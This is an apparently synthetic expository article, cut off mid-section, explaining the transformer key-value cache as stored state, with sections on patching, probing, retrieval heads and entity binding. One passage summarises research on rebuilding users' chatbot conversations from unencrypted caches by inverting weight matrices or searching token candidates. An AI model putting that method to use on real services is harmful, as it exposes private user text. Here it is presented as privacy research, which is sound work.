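# The key-value cache as stored state in transformer language models

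## What is the key-value cache, and why call it state?

The key-value cache, or KV cache, stores intermediate results that a transformer language model computes as it processes text. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the neural network design behind most large language models. For every piece of text already processed, the cache holds a set of vectors (lists of numbers). The model computes each new prediction from the newest piece of text and these stored vectors. Engineers adopted the cache to save time, since without it the model would have to process the whole text again for every word it generates. Researchers also study the cache by copying it, cutting pieces out of it or overwriting it, and then measuring how the model's output changes.

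A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its result back, and the vector being updated at each position is called the residual stream. A layer has two parts: attention, which uses several heads in parallel to bring in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network, which then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is therefore the only operation that links one token to another, as Laus, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues point out in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026). After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

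### One attention step

A head computes three vectors at every position. Write x for the residual stream at that position (after a rescaling step called normalisation), and WQ, WK and WV for three matrices of trained weights:

query: q = x · WQ

key: k = x · WK

value: v = x · WV

The query encodes what the position looks for, the key what later positions can find it by, and the value what it passes on. At position i, the head compares its query with the key of every position j up to and including i:

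score: sⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

weight: aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(sᵢ)]

output: oᵢ = a₁v₁ + … + aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the number of components in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a range where training is stable. The second line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads, multiplies them by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

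Take the text "the red door" and an imaginary head with d = 4 whose query at "door" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

| Token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| red | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 10, 0, 0) |
| door | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 0, 4, 0) |

The output is (0.09, 6.65, 0.98, 0), mostly the value of "red". Doubling that value would double its contribution and leave the weights unchanged, since editing a value changes only what its own position contributes. Editing a key changes how much every position contributes. If the key of "red" is replaced with zeros, the score of "red" drops to 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, and the output becomes (0.21, 2.12, 2.30, 0).

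### Prefill, decoding and the size of the store

Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass and stores the keys and values of every prompt token. In decoding, it produces one token at a time. At each layer, it computes a query, key and value for the newest token, adds the key and value to the store, and uses the query to attend to all the stored keys and values. Old queries aren't needed again, because the attention output at a position uses only that position's query. A cache entry consists of the keys and values of one position across all layers and heads.

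A cache entry never depends on text that comes later, because a rule called the causal mask sets the attention weight of all later positions to zero. At the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token itself and perhaps its position. Attention there reads only from that position and earlier ones, so the residual stream entering the second layer depends only on the text up to that token. The same holds at every layer above. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, checked this by changing one field in a prompt, and the keys and values before the field differed by exactly 0.0. Entries after the field can differ, since from the second layer upward each one can reflect any of the text before it.

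The size of the cache is a simple product:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × d × bytes per number

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's Llama-3-8B as a running example, with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and vectors of 128 numbers. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, each token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, where the first 2 counts one key and one value. A context of 131,072 tokens then needs 17,179,869,184 bytes, or 16 GiB. *KV-Fold* (Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same amount, as 17.18 GB, for Llama-3.1-8B at that length. The model's 8.03 billion weights take about 16 GB at the same precision, so at full length the cache is larger than the weights. Every decoding step reads the whole cache, so memory traffic commonly limits the speed of generation more than arithmetic does.

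### In what sense the cache is state

In control theory, a system's state is whatever one must know now to work out its future behaviour from future inputs, without referring to the past. The cache fits that definition because, given the model's weights, the cache and the newest token determine both the next-token probabilities and the updated cache. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) derives this result formally from the fact that appending tokens leaves earlier positions unchanged, and calls the cache an exact realisation of the model's internal state.

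Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar view in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* by comparing transformers with recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries one fixed-size vector from each token to the next. They describe a layer as taking the current token's vector and a state matrix and returning updated versions of both. The matrix always has one row in a recurrent network, while in a transformer it consists of the keys and values and gains a row with every token. Capping the number of rows turns the transformer into a recurrent network with bounded memory, but requires a rule for choosing which rows to drop.

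The text could also serve as the state, though, because the text and the weights together determine the whole cache. This is the case against treating the cache as special. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the cache is entirely redundant, because keys and values are fixed projections of the residual stream and so hold no information that the residual stream lacks. This is right as a claim about information. In Llama-3-8B, for example, 17 bits are enough to identify any of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while each token's cache entry takes up about a million bits.

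The practical side of their argument is weaker. They propose to store a single residual vector per token, 5 KB for Google's Gemma 3-4B against 136 KB for the full entry, and to rebuild keys and values at any layer from it. One matrix multiplication rebuilds the keys and values of the layer the vector came from, but deeper layers have their own residual vectors, and computing those means running attention over all the earlier positions again. Storing a vector for each of the 34 layers would avoid that, but it would take 170 KB, more than the cache it replaces. The cache therefore stores the results of computation that would take substantial work to repeat, even if those results can be redundant as information.

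Cached and recomputed results can differ slightly because of rounding. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with and without a cache on six models of up to 4 billion parameters and got identical text every time. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, generated up to 128 tokens on school mathematics problems with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, using 16-bit arithmetic, and the two texts diverged in every case. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the cached and uncached routines add in different orders. With 32-bit arithmetic, the changed tokens disappeared. The proof in Qasim and colleagues assumes that the order of operations stays the same, so these results don't contradict it in principle. The rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens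 is chosen, but they carry no information about the text.

Nadali and colleagues report a result that is harder to reconcile with the algebra. They feed a long text to a model in chunks and carry the complete cache from each chunk to the next, which in exact arithmetic is the same computation as one long pass. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B the average log-loss per token settled about 0.04 nats above that of the single pass, and on a smaller Qwen model, switching from 16-bit to 32-bit precision shrank the gap by only 2.8%. They interpret the gap as a shift into a slightly different regime of attention. It seems at least as likely that the two implementations differ in how they handle masking or positions.

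Two facts give the word "state" its force all the same. The first is that keys and values are the only channel between positions. Whatever the fifth token contributes to a prediction at position 500 has to pass through them, either directly or by way of the entries in between. (During decoding there is one other route, the visible one, because each sampled token re-enters the model as its next input.)

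The second is that the cache corresponds to the text only if nobody alters the cache. If an experimenter deletes the entries for the opening sentence, the result differs from the cache of the shortened text, because the model computed all the later entries with that sentence present. Li's experiments include a cache in which one field has new keys and values but everything after it still reflects the old field. *InfoFlow KV* (Teng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that compute caches for several documents separately and then join them. In the joined cache, no document's entries reflect the documents before it, though they would after one continuous pass. There may be no text that would produce such caches. The model still runs on them, but the visible text no longer determines its behaviour, so predicting that behaviour requires knowing what is in the cache.

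### How groups of entries share the weight

Many interventions add a group of entries to a cache, remove one or replace one. A short identity shows what this does to a single head. Split the entries into groups A and B, and let M(A) and M(B) be the sums of exp(s) over each group. Let o(A) be the output the head would give if only group A existed, and o(B) likewise. The numerator of the full output is the sum of exp(s)·v over all entries, which equals M(A)·o(A) + M(B)·o(B), and the denominator is M(A) + M(B). Dividing gives

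output = (1 − λ) · o(A) + λ · o(B), with λ = M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)]

He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, derived this form for learned prefixes, which are trained keys and values placed before the text. Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026) use the general version in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* and call the sums M the attention mass.

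The share λ depends on the number and scores of the competing entries. Let group B be one entry with a score of 2, so that its mass is exp(2) = 7.39. Beside three entries that score 0, its share is 7.39 / 10.39 = 0.71. Beside 3,000 such entries, it is 7.39 / 3,007.39 = 0.0025. To keep a share of 0.71 in the longer context, the entry would need a score of about 8.9, because a thousandfold increase in competing entries raises the required score by ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. An inserted entry that dominates a short prompt may therefore have almost no effect in a long one. Real heads do not give all unrelated text a score of 0, and some put much of their weight on an attention sink, a position that draws attention while contributing little content. This calculation therefore can't replace testing, but it is a reason to test an intervention at several context lengths.

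The same identity explains a difficulty in shrinking caches. *The KV-Surgeon* (2026) considers several compressed blocks in one cache. If compression lowers a block's mass, attention moves to the neighbouring blocks, even if the block's own output is perfect. Zweiger and colleagues show that keys alone cannot always repair this. For a query of all zeros, every score is 0, so a block's mass equals its number of entries, and a block of 100 entries cannot match the mass of a block of 5,000. They therefore attach a number to each compressed key and add it to that key's score.

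The identity is exact for one head and one query. It does not extend to the whole model, because changing one layer's output changes the residual stream, which in turn changes the queries at every later layer and the keys and values computed there for new tokens.

### Architectures that store something different

Current models vary the scheme in several ways. Rotary position encoding rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the cached keys encode position but the cached values do not. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key-value head. Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so its cache is a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. Latent attention stores one shorter vector per token in each layer, from which the model reconstructs the keys and values of all heads. A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent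 entries and can discard the rest, so older text reaches it only through intermediate positions or other layers. In Gemma 3-4B, 29 of the 34 layers work this way. Linear attention replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size state that each token updates.

In the last case there are no separate entries to edit. Qwen3.5-4B, one of three models that Loos and Eberle (2026) study in *KV-Cache Patching*, uses linear attention in 24 of its 32 layers, so copying its "cache" mostly means copying those fixed-size states. Results about single entries come from full-attention layers and may not apply to linear-attention layers.

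### Probing, patching and recovery

Most of the evidence about what a cache contains comes from two methods. The first uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the truth of a statement, from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain the property in a readable form, but the model may not use it. Li notes that a token's vectors can hold both a conclusion and the raw facts behind it, and a probe will find both. A probe that reads the residual stream may also find information that never reaches a later token through a given layer. In Llama-3-8B, for example, each layer computes only 2,048 numbers of keys and values from a residual vector of 4,096 numbers.

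Cache patching directly tests whether a model uses what is stored in its cache. The experimenter runs a model on two different texts, or two models on the same text, and then replaces some cache entries in one run (the recipient) with the corresponding entries from the other (the donor). If the recipient's behaviour shifts toward the donor's, the swapped entries carried information that affects behaviour. The last prompt token needs special care because processing it both adds a cache entry and produces the first prediction. When Loos and Eberle patch the cache entries for a whole prompt from one model into another, they run both models at that position, taking the entry from the donor and the prediction from the recipient. One weakness of patching is that the mixed cache may be one the model would never produce by itself, and the model may respond to it in unusual ways.

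Recovery expresses the result as a share of the full change:

recovery = (patched − unpatched) / (full change − unpatched)

In Li's experiments, a recovery of 0 means that the model behaves as it did with the outdated cache, and a recovery of 1 means that it behaves as it does after a clean recomputation. Suppose the probability of the answer "deny" is 0.10 with the old cache, 0.90 after recomputation and 0.30 after a partial patch. Recovery is then (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25. The figure depends on the scale, and in log-odds the same patch has a recovery of 0.31. When the results with the old cache and after recomputation are close, the denominator is small, so a little noise can push recovery below 0 or above 1.

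## What does a cache entry hold besides its own token?

Someone who has a prompt's cache and the model's weights can often rebuild the prompt word for word. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied this as a privacy risk, because services usually keep caches unencrypted. They rebuilt 1,000 samples of real chatbot conversations from the cache and compared them with the originals using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and equals 1 for a perfect match.

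### Rebuilding the text

At the first layer, the residual stream contains only the token's embedding x, the fixed vector the model assigns to each token in its vocabulary. The first layer's value is v = x · WV. If WV is square and invertible, multiplying v by the inverse of WV gives x, and looking x up among the embeddings gives the token. The same method works for keys once the rotation that encodes position is undone. On Llama-7B, an older model with square matrices, this method scored 1.000.

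The method usually fails on models with grouped-query attention, because a layer's keys and values then contain fewer numbers than the residual vector, so many residual vectors would give the same entry. It scored 0.071 on Llama-3.1-8B but 1.000 on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Luo and colleagues attribute the higher score to projections of high rank relative to the size of the residual vector, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the ratio of key numbers to residual numbers is one to four in both models.

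In deeper layers, inverting the matrix gives at best a residual vector that already mixes the token with earlier text, so it matches no embedding. The researchers instead run the model with each candidate for the token and compare the resulting entry with the stored one. They can do this once the earlier tokens are known, because an entry depends only on the text up to its own position. The correct candidate's entry is usually far closer to the stored one than the others are.

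With a generic threshold for "far closer", scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.92 across five models. Errors compound because each comparison depends on the earlier tokens being right. At 92% accuracy per token, a ten-token passage comes out entirely correct only 43% of the time. With thresholds calibrated on known text, the entries from the first, middle or last layer alone were enough to raise the scores to at least 0.98.

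The search depends heavily on having the right weights. When the calibrated search used a base model's weights on the cache of its fine-tuned version, it scored 0.89 at the first layer, 0.26 at the middle layer and 0.76 at the last. With a separately trained model's weights, it scored below 0.1.

These results show that an entry identifies its own token when the preceding text is known, but not how much the entry reveals about that text.

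### Traces of earlier tokens

In theory, a single vector can identify everything before it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token, for standard transformers with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training. They also compared the vectors from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

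The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision. At 16 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 bits, enough to identify an arbitrary string of about 3,850 tokens at 17 bits each. Some longer strings must share a vector. Even when two vectors differ, the difference may be too small or too complex to decode. Nikolaou and colleagues rebuilt 100 prompts of 20 tokens on GPT-2 Small without error, but their algorithm used the vectors at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work.

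*MEMENTO* (2026) offers a more practical measure, taken on the keys and values themselves. Its models write a short summary after each block of reasoning and then continue without access to the block. The researchers put a five-digit passcode in a block and trained a probe on the cached keys and values of the summary tokens. The summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode, yet the probe read the digits with 60–70% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The probe still reached 26.7% on Qwen3-8B and 23.0% on Qwen3-32B when applied to later summaries, which could not attend to the block. It did no better than chance on entries computed before the passcode appeared. Information about a token can therefore reach other tokens' entries and pass from those to later ones. Ordinary models may carry less of this information, since the models tested had learned to work from summaries.

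### Why punctuation seems to hold so much

Some kinds of token may hold more context than others. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) scores a token by how well a trained decoder can rebuild the text before it from that token's vectors alone. A small trained network combines the token's hidden states (its residual-stream vectors) from all layers into one vector, and a trainable copy of the original model predicts the preceding text from that vector. The lower the prediction loss, the more context the token is counted as holding.

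On fragments of Wikipedia, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks scored best in every model tested from the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Nouns scored worst. The researchers suggest that models use these minor tokens to collect the meaning of the surrounding text. Part of the reason may be simpler, since a comma has little meaning of its own to represent, and a model needs a good deal of context to predict the noun after "the". The score also includes what the decoder could have guessed without the vector, so the predictability of the preceding text could affect the ranking.

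Razzhigaev and colleagues then deleted such tokens from the input of two benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, while BABILong-4k scatters relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B.

| Text given to the model | MMLU | BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Without articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
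| Without punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| Without common function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
| Without function words or punctuation | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| Without words and marks that GPT-4o judged dispensable | 40.3% | 36.0% |

The last row matters most because deleting every function word can change what a question means. The more careful deletion in that row lowered scores by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and 2.8 to 6.1 points on BABILong across the four models tested. These losses are consistent with the models storing information on minor tokens, but they could have other causes. The deletions produce text unlike most of the models' training text, and there is no comparison with deleting the same number of nouns.

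LLM-Microscope also examines hidden states rather than the cache itself, and the cached keys and values may leave out part of what those states contain. Its score includes the output of the last layer, from which the model computes no keys or values.

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on short logic puzzles, then set the hidden-state vectors of chosen tokens to zero, one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, accuracy collapsed when they zeroed the periods and question marks and stayed high when they kept only those tokens. The same held in one of 24 layers of a DeepSeek model and in none of Gemma's. Much of the GPT-2 result comes from the question mark, which ends the example prompts and so probably sits where the model produces its answer. Zeroing that vector would remove the answer regardless of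 the role punctuation plays.

Their other test avoids this problem. They replaced the vector at the first period with the one from a different prompt, then asked the model about the other prompt's first sentence. At layer 4 of the DeepSeek model, about 60% of the answers matched the other prompt, compared with about 20% at the remaining layers. The replacement had little effect on Gemma. Some models evidently move a sentence's content to its period, but this isn't a general rule. The test doesn't show whether they also store conclusions there.

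### Training a segment into its separator

A model can also learn to store text this way. *SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) restricts attention so that each token can attend only to the first few tokens, the n most recent tokens and all earlier separators, such as commas, periods and line breaks. Once a segment is more than n tokens back, later tokens can directly access only its separators' entries. Training under this restriction therefore pushes the model to store what matters about a segment in those entries.

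A model with 160 million parameters, trained from scratch on about 300 billion tokens with n = 64, kept the cache entries of distant separators. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity (lower is better) was 40.1, compared with 34.8 for full attention and 44.0 for a version that kept no distant separators. The model with separators also kept more entries, 25% of the full cache compared with 15% for the version without them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of separators.

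A test without retraining controls for this better. With n = 256, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 77.2% of a set of school mathematics problems using 47% of the cache, compared with 77.8% with full attention. When the same share of the cache went to recent tokens instead of separators, it solved 70.9%. Keeping every eighth or sixteenth token instead of the separators also gave clearly worse results. Separator entries in an ordinary model therefore seem to be more useful than an equal number of other entries. But each prompt began with eight worked examples, and a short problem with its solution often fits within 256 tokens, so the separators may have preserved the examples more than the problem itself.

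Chen and colleagues also hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. The model succeeded in most settings, even though the cache no longer held any of the sentence's entries except possibly those for its separators. A version without distant separators failed.

### Names and roles

Entries at content words also hold more than the word itself. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 models short texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about the relationships. They then mixed internal states from different texts, much as in cache patching.

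In one experiment, Qin and colleagues replaced the vectors at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a text in which Eve's mother was Daisy. If the vectors at "Eve" had worked as a record of her mother's name, the model should have named Daisy. Instead, it put Eve in Beth's place in the family, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. Qin and colleagues conclude that the vectors combine a name with a role, meaning a place in the structure of relationships that doesn't depend on who fills it. The two parts roughly add together. Subtracting a name's vectors in one role from its vectors in another gives a "role difference", and applying it to two other names made the models answer as if those two people had swapped places.

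The cache needs to support lookup in both directions between names and roles. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model has to go from the name Beth to her role, then to her mother's role, and then to her mother's name. The key should contain the name and the value the role for the first step, and the reverse for the last.

Qin and colleagues tested this by averaging keys or values over many versions of a text with different names, which removes anything specific to a name. The models still answered correctly when name information remained only in the keys of the first half of the key-value memory and the values of the second half, but they failed with the reverse arrangement. The researchers then removed name information from as many of the remaining keys and values as they could without changing the answers. Only a sparse set spread across the layers had to keep it.

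Replacing the values that lead from Alice's role to her name with the corresponding values for Daisy produced an error in only one direction. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but now named Daisy as Beth's mother. No consistent family tree fits both answers, so the model must look up the two directions separately.

Cache entries mostly do not store relationships that must be inferred by combining others. Carol's entries record her link to Beth, and the model usually works out that Alice is Carol's grandmother only when asked. There were exceptions, mainly in the family-tree tasks, where some answers depended on relationships the model had combined while reading. The texts in all these experiments stated only two relationships among three people or things, so this may not hold for long documents that state many.

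### Computing values from keys

Since a position's key and value come from the same residual vector, one may determine the other. If WK is square and has an inverse, then

v = x · WV = k · WK⁻¹ · WV

where k stands for the keys of all heads in the layer joined together, before rotation. In such a model the stored values are entirely redundant, because the keys and the weights determine them exactly. With grouped-query attention, WK is not square and the formula gives only an approximation.

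*LowRAM* (Delgado, Hazard and colleagues, 2026) predicts the values in that case. For each head, it trains a small network on the current text to predict values from keys, and it stores exact corrections for the tokens the network predicts worst. On Mistral-7B, this reduced the space for values to a third while keeping 99.0% of the original score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. The model kept 64.9% of the score without the corrections, and 57.5% with corrections but a purely linear predictor.

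This is weaker evidence of redundancy than the exact formula. In a head with vectors of 128 numbers, the network has about 49,000 parameters, as many numbers as 386 stored value vectors, so it can memorise part of the text it trains on. However, a network that had learned a general starting point needed only 2 training steps per text instead of 300, although scores on another long-text benchmark fell by 1.4 to 4.4 points. Part of the relationship between keys and values must therefore carry over from one text to another.

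Keys and values also aren't interchangeable, despite their redundancy. *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches* (2026) reports that values need about twice as many independent directions as keys to be approximated equally well, which may be why a linear map from keys doesn't fully recover them. Models tolerate errors in values much better than errors in keys. In *VFold* (2026), averaging the values of adjacent layers lowered a model's score from 80.7% to 79.5%, while averaging the keys lowered it to 2.7%. This fits how attention works, since only an error in a key changes the attention weights of other positions.

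### Recoverable information and used information

The numerical accuracy of a reconstructed cache is a poor predictor of how well the model will perform with it. Delgado and colleagues compared several ways of predicting keys and values, and methods with similar numerical errors led to clearly different benchmark scores. Some of the information in the vectors evidently affects performance much more than the rest.

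The family experiment shows the same gap for a single fact. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the vector at "Eve" almost surely differs depending on whether the text before it named Daisy or somebody else, so a good enough decoder might recover "Daisy" from it. But the model answered "Alice" when given that same vector in a new context.

An outside decoder can also do things that an attention head cannot, such as rerunning the model for one candidate token after another to find the original text. A head can only compare a query with the keys and take a weighted average of the values. When Luo and colleagues instead added the instruction "Repeat the previous content" to a cache and let the model answer, the BERTScore averaged 0.58, far below that of the calibrated search. That figure may understate what the model can read from the cache, since it also depends on how well the model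 follows the instruction. But a successful search or probe doesn't establish that the model uses the recovered information.

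## How do later tokens find and read earlier entries?

To copy one word from a text of 50,000 tokens, a head has to score that word's entry high enough to outweigh all the others. Only a few heads do this. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* and named them retrieval heads.

### Retrieval heads

The researchers used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. They checked every head at each token of the model's answer. A head counts as copying a token if the model generates that token while the head's highest attention weight is on the same token in the needle.

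retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all needle tokens

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. In models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, 45–73% of heads scored zero, and only 3–6% scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head. Pretraining seems to determine which heads these are, since a base model's scores correlated above 0.8 with those of its fine-tuned versions.

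Masking a head removes its contribution to the residual stream. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, lowered every model's needle score below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads did much less harm. The masked models still wrote fluently, but one suggested going to the beach when it should have recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered a Mistral model's score by up to 23.1%. It also hurt answers that used a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer), but hardly affected direct answers, which probably relied on knowledge in the model's weights.

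The retrieval score counts only literal copying, so a head that finds a paraphrase gets no credit. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, instead measure attention from the question to the passages needed to answer it:

query-focused score = average, over the question's tokens, of the total attention weight on the relevant passages

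They computed this on 70 questions about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by the new score were also in the top 32 by the original score. Masking the query-focused heads almost eliminated needle retrieval, while masking the same number of original heads reduced it much less. This is surprising, because the original method selects heads using the needle test. Timing may explain the result, since the new score measures attention while the model reads the question. If no head has located the needle by then, the copying heads may have nothing to guide them.

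The query-focused heads also work as a search tool. Zhang and colleagues ranked passages by the attention that 16 of these heads gave them, and the ten highest-ranked passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones. Contriever, a model built for text search, reached 79.2%.

No fixed list of heads fully describes retrieval. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying test separately at each generated token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. Masking the heads active at each step did more damage than masking an equal number from the fixed list. That comparison favours the active heads, though, because the researchers chose them by first running the model to see which heads attended to the right token.

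Retrieval heads matter over long contexts too. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) selected heads in vision-language models on inputs of about 8,000 tokens and masked them on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to 9.1% at finding text and to zero at finding images. Most other heads attend mainly to nearby tokens, and *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) notes that researchers call these streaming heads.

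### Binding: which country goes with which person?

A needle test has only one item to find, but ordinary text often has several candidates of the same kind, as in "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." To name Bob's city, the model has to pick "Thailand" over "France", and neither word's meaning shows which one goes with Bob. The problem of linking things that belong together, such as Bob and Thailand, is called the binding problem.

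Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models label each pair with a binding identifier. The label takes the form of two vectors, one added at the name and the other at the country:

vectors at "Bob" = content of "Bob" + name label for pair 2

vectors at "Thailand" = content of "Thailand" + country label for pair 2

When the question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label is paired with Bob's. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30B by replacing the residual vectors at one position in every layer while holding all other positions fixed. For later tokens, this amounts to replacing the position's cache entry.

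One experiment used a text that linked Alice to France and a second person to another country. Replacing the vectors at "France" with those of the first country in another text made the model attach the new country to Alice. Altering the rotary position encodings so that the two names appeared to trade places hardly changed the answers. The link between name and country therefore doesn't depend on where the tokens sit in the text.

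In the most direct test, Feng and Steinhardt changed only the labels. They averaged the difference between the vectors of the second and first countries over 500 samples. Averaging removes almost everything about particular countries, so what remains should be the difference between the two labels. They added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from at least 0.99 to at most 0.03, because the model now gave each person the other's country. Switching the labels of the names instead had the same effect. Switching both restored accuracy to at least 0.97, and random vectors of the same length had no effect.

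The labels partly transfer between tasks. In a version with three pairs, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.33, Feng and Steinhardt erased the labels and replaced them with differences measured on other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own labels, 0.80 with labels from a task about fruits, 0.71 with labels from one about coloured shapes and 0.47 with labels from short biographies. The interventions worked better in larger models. One exception was a question-answering task in which the model used a different scheme, which they call direct binding.

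### The lookback mechanism, step by step

How does a matching label turn into an answer? Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with 80 layers. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. According to their account, the model answers as follows:

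1. It labels each item by order of appearance. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink.
2. Attention copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the position of "beer". There they serve as an address, stored beside beer's own label, "first drink".
3. When the question mentions Bob and the bottle, attention brings a second copy of their labels to the final token of the prompt. This copy serves as a pointer.
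4. The final token's query contains the pointer and the key at "beer" contains the address. They match, so the head attends to "beer", and the value brings back the payload, "first drink".
5. "First drink" now becomes a pointer itself. In later layers it matches the same label at "beer", and this time the payload is the word "beer".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 2 to 4 the binding lookback and step 5 the answer lookback. They suggest that models learn this arrangement because the story comes before the question. Storing an address beside useful content lets a model delay the work until a question requires it.

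The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment with two prompts. The recipient prompt told the story above but asked about Carla's cup, so the correct answer was "coffee". In the donor prompt, Carla and her cup came first and the drinks were new, so the correct answer was "tea". The researchers copied the donor's residual vector at the final token into the recipient. When they did this after layer 56, the recipient answered "tea", as expected if the vector already contained that word. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the recipient answered "beer", the first drink in its own story. This makes sense only if the vector represented "the first drink", since a vector containing the word "tea" would have produced "tea" and one containing Carla's name would have produced "coffee".

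Another experiment tested whether there are two copies of each label. When Prakash and colleagues switched the labels at the characters and objects in the story, the model's answer stayed the same, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. When they made the same switch but froze the vectors at the drinks, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink. This effect appeared between layers 20 and 34.

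A further lookback appears when the story says that one character can watch the other. Between layers 24 and 31, changing the vectors at both that sentence and the question had an effect, but changing them at only one of the two did not. This again fits an address and a pointer that have to match.

Each experiment used 80 examples built from templates, all of which the model had answered correctly. The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. On BigToM, a set of more natural stories, the stages occurred in similar layers, but the model stored the labels along different directions in its vectors. A label may therefore play the same role in two kinds of text but be represented by different vectors, which limits how far Feng and Steinhardt's result about transfer between tasks can extend.

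The interventions changed residual vectors rather than keys and values, so the division into key and value in step 4 is partly inferred from how attention works. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes a similar division on theoretical grounds, with roles in the keys and their occupants in the values. The division can't be the same in every layer, because Qin and colleagues' family experiments found names in the keys of the earlier layers and in the values of the later ones.

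If models leave bindings where they arose and look them up when needed, later tokens should hold little trace of them. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave each of two things its own colours and trained probes to read them at the target's token. The target's colours were only slightly easier to read there than the other thing's, by 0.07 on a Qwen model and 0.09 on a Pythia model, and the difference was gone after about 16 filler sentences. This fits a model that looks up the binding at its source each time, though a failed probe can't prove that the information is absent.

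### Position, word or direct pointer?

Stories with two characters can't show whether "first" and "second" would still work as labels in a list of twenty. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups on nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two models on all ten tasks and the other seven on two tasks.

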